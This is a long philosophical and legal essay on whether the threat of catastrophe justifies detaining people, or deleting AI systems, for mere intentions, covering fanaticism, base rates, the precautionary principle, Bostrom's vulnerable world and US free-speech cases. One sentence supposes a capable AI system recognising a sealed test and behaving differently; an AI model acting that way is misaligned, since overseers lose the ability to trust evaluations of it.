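Counting lives by expectation, which means multiplying the number of deaths by their probability, gives strange answers when the harm is human extinction. Suppose officials may kill an innocent person only if doing so saves more than 1,000 lives in expectation. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, so the officials may kill someone they know to be innocent to remove that chance, even though 999,999 times out of a million the killing would save nobody.

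The break-even point is a chance of one in eight million. It is lower for lesser wrongs. If saving ten lives would justify detaining an innocent person for a year, a chance of one in 800 million is enough. Nobody could show that a bitter virologist, or a clever teenager who hates everyone, poses a smaller risk than that. Counting future generations among the victims lowers the figure further. Multiplying every suspicion by eight billion lives would exceed the threshold that Moore compares to a dam, even on an ordinary day, and the prohibition would almost never protect anyone accused of plotting extinction.

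A higher threshold does not solve the problem. If it took a million expected deaths to justify killing an innocent person, the chance of extinction would have to be above one in 8,000, a probability that evidence could at least help to estimate. But the officials would then have to let 900,000 people die for certain when they could save them by killing one. No single threshold of expected deaths gives a believable answer in both cases. The obvious remedy is Nagel's demand that the harm be likely as well as enormous. This demand amounts to a probability floor, a level below which a danger does not count however large it is.

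### The case for a floor and the case against it

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) asks whether people should make significant sacrifices to lower the chance of an extreme disaster very slightly. Most people would say no if the reduction were small enough, but it is hard to hold that position consistently.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, and its owner dies that night.

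There are three ways out, none of them comfortable. A person can be reckless and accept the final ticket. They can be timid and refuse some swap along the way, which means that no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for a tiny drop in its probability. Or they can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same choice arises with losses, where a reckless person would accept a certain, terrible harm to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, harder to defend for losses, because extra suffering does not seem to matter less when there is already a lot of it.

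Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts the reckless option, which he calls fanaticism. He admits that it is wildly counterintuitive, but he does not trust intuitions about one-in-a-million chances because people can misjudge even much larger ones. In one study he cites, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk.

Supporters of a floor have arguments as well as intuition. Nicholas J.J. Smith argues that real decision-makers cannot calculate with unlimited precision, so any sensible rule has to tolerate small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson objects that the same tolerance would apply to the new cut-off, then to the next one, and eventually to everything. Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value is beneficial only over a very long run of choices, which nobody lives long enough to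 make. His argument is stronger for a person planning a life than for a world in which millions of officials make such choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more technical difficulty for fanatics, who must prefer some gambles to every outcome that those gambles could produce, and will sometimes give something up to avoid information.

Another reply draws on *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023), which discusses a stranger who promises an astronomical reward for the contents of someone's wallet. The paper compares the case to Pascal's argument for believing in God, which overlooks the other gods who might reward or punish belief. Coercion also has remote consequences on both sides. A virologist suspected only because of an odd remark might have a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic, but she might also have a one-in-a-million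 chance of stopping one, and locking her up removes both. When the evidence is that thin, the enormous possible harms and benefits roughly cancel. They no longer cancel when there is stronger evidence, such as a diary with dates and quantities in it.

The main practical objection to a floor is that small risks add up. Suppose officials ignore any chance below one in a million, and a million people each independently have a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The officials would ignore every one of them, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 39%. Whether a risk falls below the floor also depends on how officials divide up the possibilities. A one-in-a-million chance of an attack this year is about a one-in-365-million chance on any given day, so officials could ignore the danger if they assessed it by the day but not if they assessed it by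 the year. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that no way of ignoring remote possibilities escapes this kind of problem. Beckstead and Thomas consider repairing the floor by first grouping together all outcomes at least as bad as a given one, but they think this version is still implausibly timid.

Christian Tarsney takes a middle position. According to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, a reasonable person can be neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism, because some of these prospects may have no definite ranking. That may suit someone deciding where to donate, but it is little comfort to a prisoner whose detention was neither rationally required nor ruled out.

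These arguments are mostly about how to rank prospects in general, and a limit on coercion can be much narrower. A government that requires a minimum probability before detaining anyone can still take a one-in-a-million danger seriously. One in a million is not an especially small probability, since people fasten their seat belts against smaller risks on a short drive. The government can buy vaccines, guard laboratories and limit who may order dangerous materials, without singling anyone out for their intentions. Those measures also deal with the million small risks that add up to 39% better than a million arrests would. The minimum probability for coercion should therefore be far higher than any minimum for rational concern, and lawmakers could choose it much as they choose a speed limit.

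A floor of this kind has a real drawback. It could require officials to leave a man alone even when detaining him is the only way to remove an enormous danger, because the probability of that danger is just below the floor. Anyone who cannot accept this has to say what probability they would accept, and the same problem will arise just below it.

### Testing a hundred thousand minds

So far the probabilities have come from a diary or guesswork. In practice they are more likely to come from screening, and screening for something very rare produces mostly false positives, harmless cases flagged as dangerous. In an invented example, ten out of 100,000 minds, which could be people or AI systems, would carry out a catastrophic plan. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

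| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 98,991 | 100,000 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the minds the test flags are dangerous, even though the test sounds accurate. This is because the base rate, the share of dangerous minds in the whole population, is so low. There are about 10,000 harmless minds for every dangerous one, so a 1% error rate among the harmless produces about 100 false flags for each dangerous mind.

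People are bad at allowing for this. Wilkinson cites a study of fingerprint evidence in which jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In the example above, a test with a false-positive rate of one in a million would probably flag no harmless minds, and a flag would be right about 99% of the time. With a rate of one in 100, a flag would be right about 1% of the time, so an official who treats the two rates alike will treat a 1% chance of guilt as near-certainty.

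Correcting the mistake may still not protect the 1,000 harmless minds. Suppose each dangerous mind would kill a million people. A flagged mind has a 9-in-1,009 chance of being dangerous, which gives about 8,900 expected deaths, well over the threshold of 1,000. An official who reasons only from expected harm may therefore kill or delete all 1,009, even though she knows that about 1,000 of them are harmless. By her own arithmetic this is no mistake, because she would save nine million people and lose only a thousand harmless minds.

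The problem gets worse if a single plan would kill everyone. Catching nine of the ten plotters then saves nobody, because the tenth is still free. Each of the 98,991 cleared minds has about a one-in-99,000 chance of being the tenth, so each represents roughly 81,000 expected deaths. Passing the test no longer protects anybody, because the same official would have grounds to act against the entire population. Some people will accept this if the alternative really is extinction. But the argument would be worth considering only if officials were nearly certain about the ten plotters, and real officials would have only an estimate of how many there were.

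A limit on the risk to each individual has conflicting implications before and after the test. Before the test, a harmless mind has only a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, which may seem acceptable if it prevents a massacre. After the test, any particular flagged mind is about 99% likely to be harmless, and no plausible limit would allow anyone to kill it. Philosophers who think that principles must be acceptable to everyone they affect disagree about much the same issue. Some ask whether a person could reasonably object to the risk in advance, and others ask whether the person who ends up harmed could reasonably object to the result. For coercion, it seems better to side with the person harmed, because the official has to act against particular minds, and by then she knows how weak the evidence against each one is.

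She could also improve the evidence with a second test. If it had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, it would flag about eight of the nine dangerous minds and only ten of the 1,000 harmless ones. A mind flagged twice would then have about a 45% chance of being dangerous, though she would probably miss one more plotter. Rerunning the first test would not do this, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes. Meanwhile she could watch all 1,009 closely, which would burden the harmless ones fairly little. As long as there is time for that, she cannot claim that killing or deleting them is necessary.

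## Does precaution justify acting before anything is done?

The official who screened 100,000 minds knew how many plotters there were and how often her test was wrong, but nobody has such figures for a kind of attack that has never happened. Decision theorists distinguish risk, where people know the odds of each outcome, from uncertainty, where they know what could happen but have no usable odds. The precautionary principle is a rule for uncertainty. It holds that a grave possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has shown that the harm is likely.

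The precautionary principle gives odd results when officials apply it to people, though justifying an exception to the act requirement seems an obvious use for it. The principle developed in environmental law as a rule about chemicals and industrial processes.

### Weak and strong precaution

The case for precaution rests largely on past failures to act early. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators did too little about asbestos while its link with lung disease was unproven, and by the time scientists had established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

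The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. By that standard, the managers who found the laboratory worker's diary could not ignore it merely because they were unsure that he meant it. They would still have to decide which measures were cost-effective, and the Rio wording does not settle whether they may lock up someone who has done nothing.

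About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It says that people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. A pesticide company can meet that burden by running trials, and if they go badly, it loses a product. A man suspected of wanting to release a virus has no comparable test, and his denial proves little because a real plotter would also deny it. If he had to prove that he had no such intention before being released, he might be detained indefinitely.

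Some writers apply precaution to beliefs instead of actions. The German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics object that anyone who systematically discounts the evidence on one side will end up with distorted beliefs. For example, someone who reads diaries giving threats extra weight and discounting jokes will identify more people as plotters, even if the number of actual plotters is the same.

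### Rules built for catastrophe

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends special precautions against worst-case scenarios when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs but bring benefits much later. And sometimes no one can reliably estimate the odds.

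The point about delay does not apply well to intentions. Politicians delay acting on climate change because voters would notice the cost. After a terrorist attack, they are tempted to act rather than delay, because the burden of detention falls on a few unpopular suspects.

A companion principle from Sunstein's (2006) *Irreversible and Catastrophic* is more useful here. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, Sunstein recommends that they buy an "option" by paying something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. A company that suspends an AI system and stores a copy keeps such an option, because it can still delete the system if the evidence gets worse, whereas deleting it straight away would itself be irreversible.

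Other philosophers have turned to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is a poor rule in general. If one option pays either 7 or 6, and another pays either 15 or 5, someone following maximin must take the first, even if the second is 99% likely to pay 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

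1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example of precaution is buying insurance. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, denies that any single rule captures precaution and offers several practices from navigation as a better guide to what careful people do. Still, the four conditions are a reasonable test of when worst cases should dominate a decision, and detaining someone for an intention has trouble with the second, that the decision-maker cares little about the gains given up. A homeowner who buys insurance gives up her own money for her own peace of mind. When a government detains a man for what he wrote in his diary, it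 can easily care little about what is given up, because he bears the loss while the public gets the security.

Detention also cannot guarantee a minimum outcome, because it may fail. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows why this matters with the example of a dying lake. Nobody knows whether a certain chemical would save it. The chemical will harm animals that drink the water, which counts as −5, while the death of the lake counts as −12.

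| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the regulators should do nothing, because the worst outcome of adding the chemical (−17) is worse than the worst outcome of doing nothing (−12). Under a rival rule, minimax regret, they should add it. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight, and it is at most 5 if they add the chemical and at most 7 if they do nothing.

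Detaining a suspected plotter has the same structure. The detention may stop the attack, it may be needless, or the attack may happen anyway because a friend with a key carries it out. With these numbers, officials using maximin would leave the man alone, since the worst outcome is detaining him and still having a massacre. Officials using minimax regret would detain him. Gardiner could fairly say that maximin does not apply, because neither choice guarantees an acceptable minimum. But then his version of precaution gives officials no guidance in the cases that frighten them most.

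### Can the protective measure pass the same test?

A more basic problem with strong precaution is that stopping an activity also carries risks. Banning a pesticide can lead to crop failures, for example, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids both the pesticide and the ban. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong version "literally paralyzing" for this reason. He objects that it gives no direction at all, not that it makes people too cautious.

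According to *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Daniel Steel builds each version of the precautionary principle from three parts: how bad the harm must be, how much people must know about it, and which precaution to take. He also requires the precaution to be proportionate, which means it must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same version of the principle does not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires people to prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions.

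A version of the precautionary principle that supports acting on intentions might hold that, whenever nobody can rule out a catastrophe, the state should have the power to detain people, or delete AI systems, for what they intend. But nobody can rule out that a government would use this power to crush its opponents and make its rule permanent. Permanent tyranny could cost humanity most of its future prospects, which would make it an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. This version therefore recommends both for and against the same power, so it fails Steel's test. Restricting the principle to catastrophes does not help, because granting the power and withholding it could each lead to one.

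Asking for more evidence does help. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle agrees that the threat must be a realistic possibility. Suspending the laboratory worker's access to the virus easily meets that standard, because he has a lethal virus and a written plan, and nobody seriously thinks that taking away his key will lead to tyranny. A general power to detain people for their intentions is much harder to justify by the same standard, since governments have abused emergency powers often enough to make abuse a realistic possibility too. Efficiency then favours taking away the worker's key over locking him up. But a hundred such measures amount to a practice, and officials would have to judge that practice as a whole, as with Tenenbaum's lift operator.

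People who defend the act requirement as a safeguard against tyranny are also taking a precaution, but against a political risk. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues that constitutional precautions of this sort neglect trade-offs and can be self-defeating, as environmental precautions can. A state that could never act on an intention, however strong the evidence, might one day fail to prevent a massacre, and the government that took over afterwards might have little respect for rights. Neither fear of tyranny nor fear of a plot is therefore enough to settle the question.

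### The one percent doctrine

American policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001 tested precaution against possible attackers in practice. In *Summer Reading*, Petzold (2006) quotes a remark that the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney. Cheney told a White House meeting that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in our response". He added that the issue was the response, not the analysis.

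Treating a possible catastrophe as certain can justify far more than weighing its expected harm would. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack that would kill a million people, and that a war to prevent it would kill 50,000. The attack's expected toll is 10,000 deaths, so someone weighing expected harm would reject the war. Someone who treats the attack as certain would compare 50,000 deaths with a million and go to war. That person also has little reason to investigate further, since they would act the same way whether the true probability was 1% or 90%.

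The doctrine suited a wider change in American strategy, which now called for attacks on potential enemies before any threat was imminent, even when their capacities and intentions were uncertain. International lawyers have traditionally been readier to accept a strike against an imminent attack than a preventive war, which a state starts to remove a more distant threat. In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Jessica Stern and Jonathan Wiener argue that the new strategy amounted to adopting the precautionary principle against terrorism, with the burden of proof reversed as at Wingspread. "Rogue" states had to show that they had no weapons of mass destruction or terrorist cells, or face attack.

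The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. They found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, and the war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 civilians. As Waldron notes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books, few people who thought Iraq might have the weapons would have put the chance as low as 1%. They might have said one in five or one in three, but the doctrine made it unnecessary to argue about the number.

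One false alarm does not refute the doctrine, since a threat with a 1% chance of being real will usually turn out not to be. But a government that acted on every such threat would fight about 99 needless wars for each necessary one, and it would have to count the deaths from all of them. Stern and Wiener criticize worst-case thinking on similar grounds. They want officials to assess every risk an intervention would raise as well as those it would lower, and they note that the American government already reviewed health and environmental precautions this way but had no such review for counterterrorism. City Journal reports that Sunstein also rejects the doctrine, because a long war against terrorism may inflame people and create more terrorists.

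The consequences for individuals are just as bad. *The one per cent doctrine* (Bertram, 2008) combines the one per cent doctrine with the ticking-bomb argument for torture. A 1% chance that there is a bomb and that the prisoner knows about it would be enough to justify waterboarding him. Bertram also observes that the American government did not treat climate change as a certainty, although it too could be catastrophic. A rule barely restrains officials if they apply it only to the dangers they already want to fight.

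Even an accurate probability may not settle whether force is permissible. Katz (2022), in *Preempting Oneself*, quotes a comparison by Nozick. If country Y spins a roulette wheel with a 2.5% chance of doing as much damage to country X as a war would, X may use force to stop the wheel. But if Y is merely arming, and this creates the same 2.5% chance of war, Nozick thinks X may not attack until Y is committed to using its weapons and a countdown has begun. The obvious difference, and the one Duff relies on, is that Y's leaders can still change their minds while they are arming. Katz sees the same problem in detaining people on statistical evidence that they are dangerous. Someone who has firmly decided to attack is somewhere between a country that is arming and one that has started the countdown.

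### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Invading Iraq was a bad risk to take over a doubtful threat. The act requirement would be harder to defend in a world where the threat was real and almost anyone could carry it out.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because building a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built one at home from glass, metal and a battery.

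Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define this condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

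Threatening punishment would not deter the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would be over 8,000 people today. If each of them could destroy a city, states would need to watch everybody closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems scan the recordings, and officers look into anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

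This system would be an enormous invasion of privacy, but it would not necessarily breach the act requirement, since the police would wait for someone to start preparing. The more closely a state watches what people do, the less excuse it has for punishing or detaining them for what they intend. Bostrom says that states without universal monitoring might detain people for what they are likely to do, locking up anyone whom unreliable indicators gave more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had been lost, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He is predicting this, not recommending it, and he notes milder possibilities, such as keeping people under weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment or making only people on a watch list wear the tags.

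Bostrom's own reasoning suggests that mass detention might achieve little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might lower the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers makes a difference only if the number required lies between half the present total and the whole of it. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so the chance of this is about 10% if the uncertainty covers three orders and about 5% if it covers six. Bostrom was writing about changing people's motives, but the calculation is the same if the police arrest half the plotters. To lower the risk much, they would have to catch nearly all of them, which would mean detaining a great many harmless people as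 well.

Bostrom's paper is more careful than critics often suggest when they read it as a plea for a police state. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says that it gives one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, to be weighed against others, and he does not say which way the balance falls. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one of the critiques, similarly points out that Bostrom calls such surveillance necessary only on the assumption of something like a pathogen that a single person could use to kill billions. Bostrom also suggests starting with modest steps, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and having a few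 closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes two objections to Bostrom's premises. The first is that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is true, and it matters for technologies that would need many attackers, but it does not help if one would be enough. The second is that nobody has to assume that technology will keep developing. Bostrom partly agrees, since he wants to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but he doubts that this would be enough against a long-lasting vulnerability. Where it is possible, slowing a technology has the same advantage over policing intentions as guarding laboratories does.

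The most serious objection, which Bostrom raises himself, is that the remedy could itself be catastrophic. A surveillance system could help a despot put down any rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. Heavy policing could also radicalise people and enlarge the apocalyptic residual. Yet Bostrom thinks waiting could be dangerous, because a black ball might come with only hours or days of warning and the system would take years to build. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". As a safeguard, several independent bodies might have to consent before anyone could use it. He adds that starting carefully in calm times might prevent a worse system from being built in a panic.

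That last argument has some force, but it supports building a capacity for surveillance, and only under strict control. It gives much weaker support to a power to detain people for their intentions, because a legislature could create that power in a day if it ever had to.

### Judging a disaster that never happened

Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, argues that existing theories of emergency government give no way to judge whether a government acted legitimately when it acted early and the disaster never came. They justify drastic measures only against a present or imminent threat, as Walzer's supreme emergency does. They also rely on the public, having lived through the danger, to approve the rule-breaking afterwards. A government that averts a foreseen disaster never gets that approval, because its success prevents the emergency that would have justified its actions.

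A police chief who locks up a man because of his diary, and must then answer to a court, faces a small version of this problem. Suppose she put the chance that he was dangerous at 5%, and a month passes without an attack. With him locked up, she would expect a quiet month whether he was a plotter or harmless, so her estimate should stay at 5%, though she will be tempted to count the month as a success.

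Slate draws on a discussion in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, about how to prevent a civilisation-scale catastrophe. From it he develops a theory of how governments can legitimately act on foresight, before the danger has arrived. The quality of the forecast would then have to justify the action, as public experience of the emergency otherwise would. The police chief would have to write down her evidence and her prediction before she acted, and someone independent would have to examine them at that point, because later events may not show whether she was right.

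Some forecasts are easier to check than others. After the invasion of Iraq, inspectors could look for the weapons. If the police chief predicts that the man has a stolen vial at home, a search will show whether she was right, but if she predicts only that he would have gone through with his plan, there may be nothing to find. An AI system is unusual because a company that has suspended it could run a copy in a sealed test environment to see whether it began to carry out the plan. A capable system might, however, recognise the test and behave differently.

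## Have courts let the gravity of a danger stand in for an act?

American judges have examined the government's forecasts of enormous danger several times, and in two famous cases they accepted the size of the danger in place of proof that anyone had begun to cause it. Later judges narrowed one of those decisions and rejected the other. British lawmakers instead kept the requirement of an act but made a very small act enough.

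### The Communist Party on trial

In July 1948, a grand jury indicted the leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, a 1940 law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. Prosecutors charged them with conspiring to organise the party and to teach and advocate violent overthrow, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dennis v. United States* (1951). Prosecutors did not charge them with plotting to overthrow the government, which was a separate crime. The jury convicted all eleven defendants, and the judge sentenced all but one to five years in prison.

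Much of the evidence came from books and pamphlets, including works by Marx, Lenin and Stalin that the party used in its classes. The defendants said they would use force only to defend a government they had won lawfully, but the jurors did not believe them. The judge had told the jury to convict only if the defendants intended to overthrow the government "as speedily as circumstances would permit". He decided himself whether the defendants were dangerous enough to lose the protection of free speech, so the jury found an agreement and an intention but never considered how likely a revolution was.

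In conspiracy law the agreement is itself the act, but prosecutors charged the party leaders with agreeing to teach, not with agreeing to start a revolution on any particular day or with collecting weapons for one.

### Hand's formula

Since 1919, American courts had used Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's test of whether speech created a "clear and present danger" of some serious harm. The encyclopedia entry *Dennis v. United States 341 U.S. 494 (1951)* describes how Learned Hand, who wrote the first appeal decision, had to follow this test even though the government had offered no evidence that a revolution was close.

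Hand restated the test in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Dennis et al* (1950). Courts, he wrote, must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies as much interference with free speech as it takes to avoid the danger. If *G* is the gravity of the harm, *p* its probability and *B* the badness of the interference, this becomes:

*the interference is permissible when G × p > B*

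Hand deliberately wrote "improbability" where earlier judges might have written "remoteness". If two disasters are equally probable, he argued, it is irrational to prevent the one due tomorrow and tolerate the one due in ten years, unless we care nothing for the people who will be alive then. Delay matters only because it lowers *p*, since something may prevent the harm in the meantime and long forecasts are less reliable. Time therefore still affects the calculation, but the government no longer has to show that the harm is imminent.

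Without that condition, a grave enough harm can justify punishing a speaker even when the harm is very unlikely. Suppose that jailing a speaker has a badness of 100. If the harm is a riot with a gravity of 200, its probability must be above 50%, which in practice means that a crowd has gathered and is ready to fight. If the harm is a revolution with a gravity of a million, a probability just above one in 10,000 is enough, and a reading group with revolutionary opinions might meet that threshold even if nobody has taken a step towards revolution. The formula sets no minimum probability, so very large harms cause the same problem for it as for any other calculation of expected deaths.

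Hand considered the danger as probable as anyone could ask for short of the eve of war, citing the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the strength of Communist parties in western Europe. But most of this evidence concerned war with the Soviet Union. His own test allowed only the interference necessary to avoid the danger, yet he never estimated how much imprisoning the eleven defendants would reduce the chance of war or revolution.

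The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four of the six, adopted Hand's formula and said that the government need not "wait until the putsch is about to be executed". He went further than Hand by holding that the government did not have to show that a revolution was likely to succeed, since even a hopeless attempt would do serious damage. It was enough that the party was ready to make an attempt, and Vinson inferred this from its discipline, the state of the world and the leaders' intention to strike when the time was right. He rejected the objection that they had attempted nothing between 1945 and 1948.

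The intention thus helped to establish the probability, and the gravity of a revolution made up for whatever the probability lacked.

### Too late, or too early?

Justice Robert Jackson voted to uphold the convictions but rejected the formula. To apply it, he wrote, judges would have to predict how well Communist propaganda would work and whether the government would decay, questions that "baffle the best informed foreign offices". He thought their answers would only reflect their politics. He considered Holmes's test suitable for a hot-headed speech on a street corner, but he thought that applying it to a disciplined national organisation would protect a plot while it grew and prevent the government from acting until it was "too late". He had in mind the recent example of Czechoslovakia, where Communists had joined an elected government, taken control of the police and the unions, and seized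 power almost without bloodshed.

Jackson preferred to rely on conspiracy law. Congress could punish an agreement without requiring any further act, as it already did with price-fixing agreements between companies, and he saw no reason for it to have less power to protect the nation than to protect trade. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because companies that fix prices agree to do the harmful act itself. His objection to forecasting also counts against the convictions, since judges who cannot tell how dangerous a party is cannot tell that it is too dangerous to leave alone. He also doubted that the convictions would help much, writing that "Communism will not go to jail with these Communists."

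Justice Hugo Black noted in dissent that the defendants were charged only with agreeing to meet, talk and publish certain ideas later. Prosecutors had not accused them of attempting to overthrow the government, of any overt act designed to overthrow it, or even of saying or writing anything. Black called the charge a form of prior censorship, and hoped that a later Court would restore free speech "in calmer times".

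The other dissenter, William O. Douglas, would readily have upheld convictions for teaching sabotage or assassination, but the prosecutors had offered no evidence of either. It was legal to own the party's books, and a professor could teach them. Teaching them became a crime only if the teacher believed them, so the crime depended "not on what is taught but on who the teacher is". Douglas compared this to the old English law that made it treason to think about killing the king. He also thought that the Communists had no political prospects and that the FBI already knew who they were.

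Douglas was probably right about the danger. Prosecutions largely stopped after 1957, and no uprising followed. That is better evidence than the quiet years just after the trial, which prove no more than the police chief's quiet month did.

### From belief back to action

After *Dennis*, the government prosecuted the party's second-tier leaders. Murphy writes in *Yates v. United States 354 U.S. 298 (1957)* that prosecutors won convictions in every Smith Act conspiracy case that came to trial between 1951 and 1956.

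The run ended with the case of fourteen party leaders from California. The trial judge had read *Dennis* to mean that advocating violent overthrow was a crime whenever the speaker hoped to bring it about, whether or not the words urged anyone to act. Justice John Marshall Harlan rejected this reading in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yates v. United States* (1957), holding that evil intent does not make it a crime to teach an abstract doctrine. The speaker must urge people "to do something, now or in the future", not merely to believe something. Harlan found only about half a dozen scattered incidents in the huge trial record that might qualify. The Court ordered five acquittals and allowed new trials for the other nine, but the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Yates v. United States* reports that the charges against all of them were eventually dismissed because the government could not meet the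 new standard.

*Yates* also shows that an overt-act requirement may achieve little by itself. Prosecutors had alleged 23 overt acts, and the appeal court thought that proving one of them made up for the gap in the judge's instructions. Harlan disagreed, because an overt act in a conspiracy case need not reveal what kind of advocacy the conspirators agreed on. If two people agree to teach a doctrine and then hire a hall, the hiring is an overt act, but it does not show whether they will call for violence there.

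Harlan did not overrule *Dennis*. He read it as still allowing the government to punish people for preparing a group for future violence, if the group was large, cohesive and inclined to act, and if there was good reason to fear that it would. In practice this was hard to prove. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed another conviction in *Noto v. United States* (1961) and said that Smith Act offences "require rigorous standards of proof".

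The U.S. Supreme Court went much further in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A television crew had filmed a Ku Klux Klan leader at a rally in Ohio, telling hooded followers, some of them armed, that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. An Ohio court fined him and sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison for advocating violence. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of violence only when it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

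*Brandenburg* restored the imminence requirement that Hand had removed. The state can punish advocacy of lawless action only if that action is imminent as well as likely, and the test does not relax either requirement when the threatened harm is larger. It therefore protects advocacy of exterminating humanity next year as fully as advocacy of smashing windows next year.

Hand was right that a death in ten years is as bad as a death tomorrow, but his argument concerns equally probable disasters. Officials do not know that two disasters are equally probable, and the distant one is much easier to exaggerate. Waiting also gives people a chance to talk the speaker's followers out of acting, which was Justice Louis Brandeis's reason for insisting on imminence. That reason hardly applies to a laboratory worker who secretly plans to release a virus, since nobody knows to argue with him. *Brandenburg*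 does not protect him either, because it is a rule about advocacy. If he and a friend agreed to release the virus, the fact that they had only talked would not be a defense to a conspiracy charge.

The justices never overruled *Dennis*. They said in a footnote that it had rested on the same principle as *Brandenburg*, which is hard to believe because *Dennis* held that the government need not wait until a putsch was about to begin. Douglas wrote more bluntly in a separate opinion that *Dennis* had distorted the danger test "beyond recognition" and that the threats in the old cases had been "often loud but always puny".

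### Taking the government's word for the danger

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to these questions after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs wanted to help armed groups behave more peacefully. They hoped to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. Federal law makes it a crime to give such groups "material support", including training and expert advice. The justices ruled by six to three that the government could apply this law to the plaintiffs if they knew what the group was, even though they wanted to further only lawful activities.

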